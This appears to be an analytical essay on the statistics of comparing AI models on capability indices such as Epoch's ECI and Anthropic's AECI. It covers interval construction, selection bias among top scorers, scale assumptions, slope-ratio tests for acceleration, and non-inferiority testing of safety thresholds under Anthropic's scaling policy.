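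half-length = 1.96σ × √((1 − ρ)/2)

| Error correlation | Half-length of a comparison interval | Share of an ordinary 95% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39σ | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.98σ | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.76σ | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 22% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the comparison interval is almost exactly one standard error each way. One-standard-error bars, which Arawjo criticised as too short for judging a single score, are therefore about right for judging by eye whether two models differ, if both answered the same questions and form a typical pair. With independent errors the bars are too short, and two bars that barely separate correspond to a p-value of about 0.16.

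When the models' standard errors differ, no single multiplier suits every pair. If the errors are independent, the right multiplier ranges from 1.39 for equal standard errors to 1.96 when one score is exact. Goldstein and Healy choose a multiplier that gives the intended error rate on average over the pairs. The test is then slightly too strict for some pairs and slightly too lenient for others.

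Quasi-variances, from Firth and de Menezes, let a reader use the independence formula to get nearly the right standard error for any gap, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. The publisher, who knows the uncertainty of every gap, looks for one number per model so that any two add up to approximately the variance of the gap between those models. In the three-model example above, the square roots of these numbers are 2.92, 0.71 and 0.71. In the Elo example, they are 15, 5 and 5 whichever rating the publisher fixes, so the reference model has an error bar like any other.

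The two-developer example shows how the method can fail. A compromise that makes the percentage errors as small as possible gives every gap a standard error of about 2.1 points. That is twice the true value for models from the same developer and about 30% too small for models from different developers. The standard error is therefore overstated for gaps between a model and its successor, which are often the gaps readers care about most. A publisher should report the largest discrepancy for any pair and give separate intervals for the pairs that fit badly.

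The fit should usually be good on a single benchmark. In the studies by Chen and by Gorbett and colleagues, sharing a developer reduced the standard error of the gap between two models by only 2–7%.

Either kind of bar needs a clear label if it replaces the ordinary one. Someone who wants to know how well a model would do on new questions needs the full uncertainty in its score, including the part it shares with other models. A chart can show both, with a thick bar for comparisons inside a thin bar for the full uncertainty in the score.

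### Publishing the gaps themselves

A table of pairwise gaps avoids these compromises and is practical for a short list. Ten models have 45 pairs, and one triangular table can hold the gap and its interval for each. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* page tracks 240 models, which have 28,680 pairs, so a printed table could cover only the leaders, or each model with its predecessor and closest rival.

For longer lists, Wang plots each pair of models as a point, with the gap on one axis and its standard error on the other. Pairs with the same p-value lie on a straight line through the origin, so a reader can see which leads are significant. His interactive charts show which two models each point represents.

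Joint draws are the most flexible way to publish an index's uncertainty. Epoch AI already used them in its September analysis, recalculating the index's trend in each of 500 bootstrap samples. A file with 500 draws for 240 models would contain 120,000 numbers and be about a megabyte. Anyone could subtract one model's column from another's to get the interval for the gap between them, even if that interval is lopsided, or count how often each model comes first. A table of standard errors and correlations would be smaller but wouldn't show whether an interval is lopsided.

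When a headline is about a difference, the article should give an interval for that difference. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* does this, reporting an average gap of 8 index points between the best closed models and the best models with public weights, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. In the July table, the individual leaders' intervals were 11 to 12 points wide. The gap's interval is much narrower, partly because it averages over many dates and partly because the models share error.

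Lists should also not rank models more finely than the data allow. In September, Epoch AI's *Models* page ranked three models fourth, fifth and sixth, although all three had a rounded score of 162. Claude Opus 5 was fourth and GPT-5.5 Pro fifth, but GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.1 points ahead in the data from 1 September. A shared rank would have been more accurate.

Every score also needs a date or version number. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in the September data and 160 by November, although the model had not changed.

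Finally, the label has to say which error the bar covers. Wang points out that the confidence intervals on Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, include only the variation between runs and leave out the choice of tasks. The intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models include the choice of questions but treat each model separately, so anyone could calculate them from the score and the number of questions, and they add no information about which model is better. A useful report of the earlier 500-question example would read "B leads A by 4 points (95% interval 1 to 7), from one answer each to the same 500 questions in the same scaffold."

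### The luck of the top scorer

Even a correct interval for every pair of models doesn't account for how a reader chose which pair to compare. The model at the top of a long list usually ranks there through a combination of capability and chance.

Suppose ten equally able models answer the same 500 questions, each would score 70% on an unlimited number of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each score has a standard error of about 2.0 points. Half of the variance is shared, so it moves all ten scores together and doesn't affect their order. The other half gives each model an independent error of about 1.4 points. The largest of ten independent errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. With 50 models, it would be about 3.3 points too high.

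This luck distorts a comparison with the runner-up only slightly, because the runner-up is usually lucky too. In the example, the top two scores differ by only 0.8 points on average, and a gap needs to be about 4 points to be significant. The distortion is larger when the winner is compared with a model chosen in advance, such as last year's leader. If that model is equally able, the winner will lead it by about 2.2 points on average. Comparing the best of the ten with the worst is even more misleading. Their scores will differ by about 4.5 points on average, so the gap will look significant more than half the time, even though all ten models are equal.

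The cleanest remedy is to retest the winner and the comparison model on new questions and estimate the gap from the new results alone. Combining the new and old results would keep part of the winner's original luck in the estimate. Repeating the old questions isn't enough, because the benchmark's selection of questions may have happened to favor the winner.

If new questions are not available, a statistical model can pull extreme scores towards the average. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best estimate of a model's distance from the average is then 3²/(3² + 1.4²), or 82%, of its measured distance. A model that scored 5 points above average would get an estimate of 4.1. Epoch AI's flat priors on capability make no such adjustment, so they don't correct for luck at the top of its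 index. However, the adjustment would understate a real breakthrough.

Comparing a model with its direct successor avoids choosing from a list, but the developer may already have chosen among versions of the successor before release. If it tested several versions on a public benchmark and released the one that scored best, the published score is likely to be inflated by luck. Paired analysis doesn't remove this error, because the predecessor's score doesn't share it.

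### What a point on the scale means

All of these methods estimate how many points separate two models. They don't show whether a point always represents the same amount of capability, and more data of the same kind can't settle that.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

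*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the claim of linearity. It accepts that benchmark results can show which model is better, but argues that the size of the gap between models comes from the curve that the index assumes between capability and score. Epoch AI uses the conventional logistic curve for every benchmark, but other curves can fit the scores about as well. Without the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, any rescaling that keeps the models in order would fit the data. The essay compares this with IQ, where the test's designers decide that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145.

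A simple calculation shows how much the curve can matter. Suppose one model raises the score on a benchmark from 50% to 60%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. The table compares the two steps under the logistic curve, the bell-curve version (probit) and an asymmetric curve (complementary log-log):

| Assumed curve | Step from 50% to 60% | Step from 90% to 95% | Ratio of the later step to the earlier one |
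|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Probit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.9 |

The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable. The later step is almost twice as large as the earlier one with the logistic curve, but slightly smaller with the asymmetric curve. Each new model was an improvement in all three rows.

According to the essay, the choice of curve is a fairly minor issue for the overall picture, because the index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, but it probably affects fine details, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 was larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to o3-pro. Both steps are gaps between adjacent models, 1.6 and 0.5 points respectively in the September data, and an interval for either gap assumes the logistic curve.

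Epoch AI's claim is best read as a convention that makes the index useful for predicting benchmark scores. Good predictions don't prove that the steps are equal, as the objection says, but a gap still has meaning because it can be converted into an expected difference on a named benchmark. The size of that difference can't be read from the number of points alone. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, a gap of 4.4 points. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the score rose from 36% to 78%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, both at medium effort, were 8.0 points apart, but the score rose only from 78% to 87%. On FrontierMath, the gains for the two pairs were about the same, at 5 and 6 percentage points.

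Elo points have a more definite meaning, because a given lead always corresponds to the same odds of winning. But those odds can grow without limit even if the difference in quality is small. If judges always notice that one model's work is slightly better, that model may win 99.9% of contests and lead by 1,200 points without being 1,000 times as capable in any ordinary sense.

For a given set of joint draws, stretching the scale doesn't change the share in which the newer model is ahead, but it can completely change the size of its lead. A claim that one model is ahead of another therefore depends much less on the scale than a claim about the size of its lead. The essay gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. That update was a larger advance in minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings.

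## Using gaps to judge trends and safety thresholds

Two of Anthropic's safety decisions depend on the size of the gaps between successive models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Checking for a speed-up means comparing recent gaps with earlier ones.

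The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a new discussion of risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. For models that don't advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic may skip laborious tests such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This decision depends on a single capability gap, between the new model and one Anthropic has already assessed.

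### The slope-ratio test

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration on the AECI, its version of the Epoch index:

1. Take each model's best score at any effort setting, and keep only the models that set a new company record.
2. Choose one of these models as the breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the break and another to the scores after it.
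4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic ran the test with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

Stretching the whole scale by 10% widens a single gap by 10% but leaves a ratio of slopes unchanged, because both slopes grow by the same factor. The ratio still depends on the index's assumed curve between capability and score. In the earlier example of two steps on one benchmark, changing the curve halved the ratio between the steps, and it could do the same to a ratio of slopes.

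Anthropic cautioned that the line runs through only a few models, that the error bar on Mythos Preview is large, and that nobody could know whether later models would continue the trend. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks or models, the bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This check is sensible because if each release had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten releases would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

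Anthropic uses the test mainly to rule out acceleration, since AI can't be making capability rise faster if capability isn't rising faster. A high ratio only starts an inquiry into the cause, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused this one. First, staff involved in the work said in interviews that the gains came from human research done without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public. Second, the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever earlier models contributed, not what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. Third, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but progress also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculated an overall speed-up of less than two times. Fourth, major discoveries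 credited to the model in early reports proved less significant when Anthropic followed them up.

### A slope made from one gap

When the break is at the previous model, the later line has only two points on it, the previous model and the new one. Its slope is then

later slope = gap / time between the two releases

The slope between two models is the gap in their scores divided by the time between their releases, so any error in the gap is divided by that time too. If the gap has a standard error of 2 points and the releases are two months apart, the slope has a standard error of 12 points a year. If the releases are six months apart, the standard error is 4 points a year, and if they are a year apart, it is 2.

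Mythos Preview came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to eight models up to Opus 4.6, and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. If Opus 4.6 lay exactly on the line, the gap between the two models was two months of the earlier trend plus 5.8 points (13.6/6 + 5.8), or about 8.1 points. That is a rate of 48 points a year, 3.6 times the earlier one. If the gap has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 5.3, even if the earlier slope is exact. That would be good evidence that scores rose faster over those two months, but not that the pace had at least doubled.

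Extra releases within the same period do little to make the slope more precise. If all models have equal and independent errors, three evenly spaced models give the slope the same standard error as the first and last alone, and four reduce it by only about 5%, because the models at the ends of the period largely determine the slope. A developer who wants a more precise slope has to wait for releases that extend the period.

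Mixing editions of an index can distort a trend as much as random error can. Epoch AI's scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, released 69 days apart, differ by 10 points, which looks like a rate of 53 points a year. If 2 of those 10 points came from the change of edition, they would account for 11 of the 53 points a year.

Keeping only record-setting models biases the trend. Suppose a new model is truly 1 point better than the old one and the gap has a standard error of 2. The new model will set a record 69% of the time, and its measured lead will then average 2.0 points, twice the true value. Otherwise, the model drops out of the trend, so its low score doesn't offset the high ones and the latest slope tends to be too steep.

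### Why consecutive gaps mislead

A natural way to look for acceleration is to compare the latest gap with the one before. But the two gaps share a model. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the scores of three successive models, with independent model-specific errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ that each have a standard error of τ. The errors in the two gaps are

first gap: e₂ − e₁

second gap: e₃ − e₂

Each gap has a variance of 2τ². The middle model's error appears in both gaps with opposite signs, so their covariance is −τ² and their correlation is −τ²/(2τ²), or −0.5. If the middle model's score is too high, the first gap is too large and the second is too small.

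The change from one gap to the next is

(X₃ − X₂) − (X₂ − X₁) = X₃ − 2X₂ + X₁

The change between the two gaps counts the middle score twice, so that score's variance counts four times. The total variance is τ² + 4τ² + τ² = 6τ², which gives a standard error of √6·τ, or about 2.4τ, compared with 1.4τ for a single gap. Treating the two gaps as independent would give 2τ, which is too small.

An error that shifts all three scores equally cancels out of both gaps and the change between them. Model-specific error grows with each subtraction, so even when a gap is known well, it may be unclear whether gaps are widening.

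For example, suppose three successive models have true scores of 150, 152 and 154, so progress is steady. If the middle model's measured score is 1.5 points too low, the gaps appear to be 0.5 and 3.5 points, a sevenfold acceleration. If it is 1.5 points too high, the gaps are reversed and progress seems to have nearly stopped.

When each gap has a standard error of 2 points, the change from one gap to the next has a standard error of about 3.5 points and must reach 6.8 points to be statistically significant. If the three releases are two months apart, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of about 21 points a year, which is larger than Anthropic's earlier trend.

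### A jump or a faster pace

A model far above the old trend line could mean that progress has permanently sped up, or that capability jumped once and progress will continue at the old rate. Distinguishing between the two requires results from later models, which should stay about the same distance above the old line after a single jump but move further above it if progress has sped up.

Opus 4.7, the next model, scored about 1.0 point above the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 result as within error bars of the historical trend. The slope-ratio calculation excluded Opus 4.7 because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. Excluding it is defensible if the aim is to track the best available model, but it means a release on the old trend couldn't lower the ratio.

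In September, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 about as far above the old line as other recent models in its class. It concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview was probably "a one-time event" that had raised the line, rather than a lasting acceleration. This reasoning is sound but limited. If the pace had doubled in April, the distance from the old line should have grown by another 5.5 points by September.

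The recent slope on its own is much weaker evidence. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Claude Mythos 5, which came out 12 weeks earlier. That is a rate of 11 points a year, close to the old 13.6. But the gap has a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from −6 to 28 points a year, which includes both no progress and twice the old rate.

METR had more data by November, including results for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty, mostly on the low side. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested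 that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

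The same points can fit trends of different shapes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several alternative lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old slope didn't fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Two of the unreleased models were 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at METR's recent rate of 29 points a year. Gaps this small are easy to confuse with noise, even when the slope over a year is clear.

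Testing how well each shape predicts later models is a more systematic way to choose between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, measured their errors on models from the following six months, added one observation, and repeated. It then left out observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

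This method doesn't depend on a breakpoint that someone picked after seeing the latest model. It also draws on years of releases, so an error in one score matters less. But it can't identify a change that began with the latest release, because it needs later models to test the prediction.

Even a clear bend in a trend doesn't show what caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued after METR's report that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up could be a late effect of the same training methods rather than a result of using AI in research. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and acknowledged that other factors had probably influenced its start.

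That share matters because Anthropic's threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the part due to AI at about 1.7 times the normal pace. Raising METR's factor of 2 to the power 0.8 gives the same figure. Applying the same power to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.4, which includes the threshold of 2.

Precise wording near a threshold can therefore mislead. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With uncertainty of this size, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2.03. The estimate rules out a doubling only if its upper limit is below 2.

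### Showing that a new model is not much more capable

The same reasoning applies to judging whether a new model is more capable than one already assessed. If the gap is "within error bars", the data are compatible with no difference and with every other difference inside the interval. Less precise measurements make this result more likely, because wider intervals contain zero more often.

What a safety decision needs is an upper limit on the gap. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts with a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The version for AI models takes three steps:

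1. Before seeing the results, choose the smallest lead that would change the safety assessment.
2. Estimate the gap and its standard error by a method that accounts for shared error.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the gap. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, and it has to lie below the margin.

Suppose the new model leads by 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.5, and a lead of 3 points would matter. The gap is far from significant, but its upper limit is 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.5, or 3.5 points. The evidence fails to rule out a lead that matters. The table compares this case with three others, using the same margin:

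| Gap | Standard error | Significantly above zero? | Upper limit | Rules out a 3-point lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | No | 3.5 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | No | 2.6 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | Yes | 2.8 | Yes |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | No | 8.9 | No |

In the third row, the new model is definitely better, but by less than the margin. In the last row, a reader who looked only at significance would find no difference, even though the lead could be almost 9 points.

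Even if two models are exactly equal, the test has an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point lead only when the gap's standard error is at most about 1.2 points. If the new model is truly 1 point ahead, the limit drops to 0.8 points. Getting this precision will usually require running both models on the same benchmarks.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about risk that statistics can't settle. It may help to convert the margin from points into time. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, 3 points was nearly three months of progress, while at 29 points a year it is between five and six weeks. The reference model also needs to stay the same until the next full assessment. If each of five releases beats its predecessor by 2 points, each could pass a 3-point test against the model before it, but the last would be 10 points ahead of the model that Anthropic examined in full.

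### How system cards word the claim

Developers use several phrases for a model that raises no new concern, and these phrases require different evidence. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as its most capable Sonnet model but said it "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its larger models. This claim is the easiest to support because the new model is expected to be worse than the reference. If it trails by 4 points with a standard error of 2, the upper limit of the gap is −0.7, so the data rule out any lead.

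Anthropic called the AI research abilities of Mythos 5.1, which set a record on the AECI, "comparable" to those of Mythos 5 and, in its conclusion, "comparable to or slightly stronger than" those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. It did not say how large a difference would still count as comparable. On the AECI, Mythos 5.1 leads Mythos 5 by 2.5 points and Opus 5 by 1.25. Ruling out a 3-point lead would require a standard error below 0.3 points for the gap to Mythos 5 and below 1.1 points for the gap to Opus 5. With a margin of 5.8 points, the distance of Mythos Preview from its trend, the standard error for the gap to Mythos 5 could be as large as 2.0 points.

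The published error bars can't show whether these conditions hold. The card gives a sample size with each score: 46 for Mythos 5.1, 64 for Opus 5 and 97 for Mythos 5. These are probably numbers of benchmarks. If so, the newest model, Mythos 5.1, has fewer than half as many as Mythos 5, and the gap between their scores may include errors from benchmarks that only one of them was run on.

Critics have complained about the missing margin in other tests too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also worried that a series of modest improvements could hide the moment when a model becomes dangerous.

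### Evidence besides the index

A general index can also miss the ability that matters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, discusses an internal model that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, but that Anthropic found "somewhat more capable" and noticeably more useful for its own work. A tight upper limit on the AECI gap would not have shown the size of that difference in usefulness.

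Anthropic relies mainly on other evidence for its decisions about automated research. For Mythos 5.1, as for earlier models, the most important evidence came from daily use inside the company. The model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, failed to check important claims and ignored key instructions.

Anthropic also used CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored under 85%, slightly below Opus 5 and above Mythos 5. Comparing a score with a fixed threshold is a more direct way to rule out a capability than measuring the gap between models, though it depends on whether 85% is the right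 threshold. The order of the models is less reliable, since staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work.

METR's outside tests of Mythos 5.1 gave less support for the word "comparable". The model did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on two tests that required more judgement.

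Such tests stop providing an upper limit on capabilities once models do well on all of them. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up research. Mythos Preview passed the top human thresholds, so the tasks could no longer rule out such a speedup. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had the same difficulty when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but METR could not use them to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

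Staff surveys are a weak substitute. In Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview, 1 of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, the 95% interval for the share with that view would run from almost zero to 27%. The survey also measures only opinion. METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in an earlier risk report, criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

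The disagreement grew in November. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
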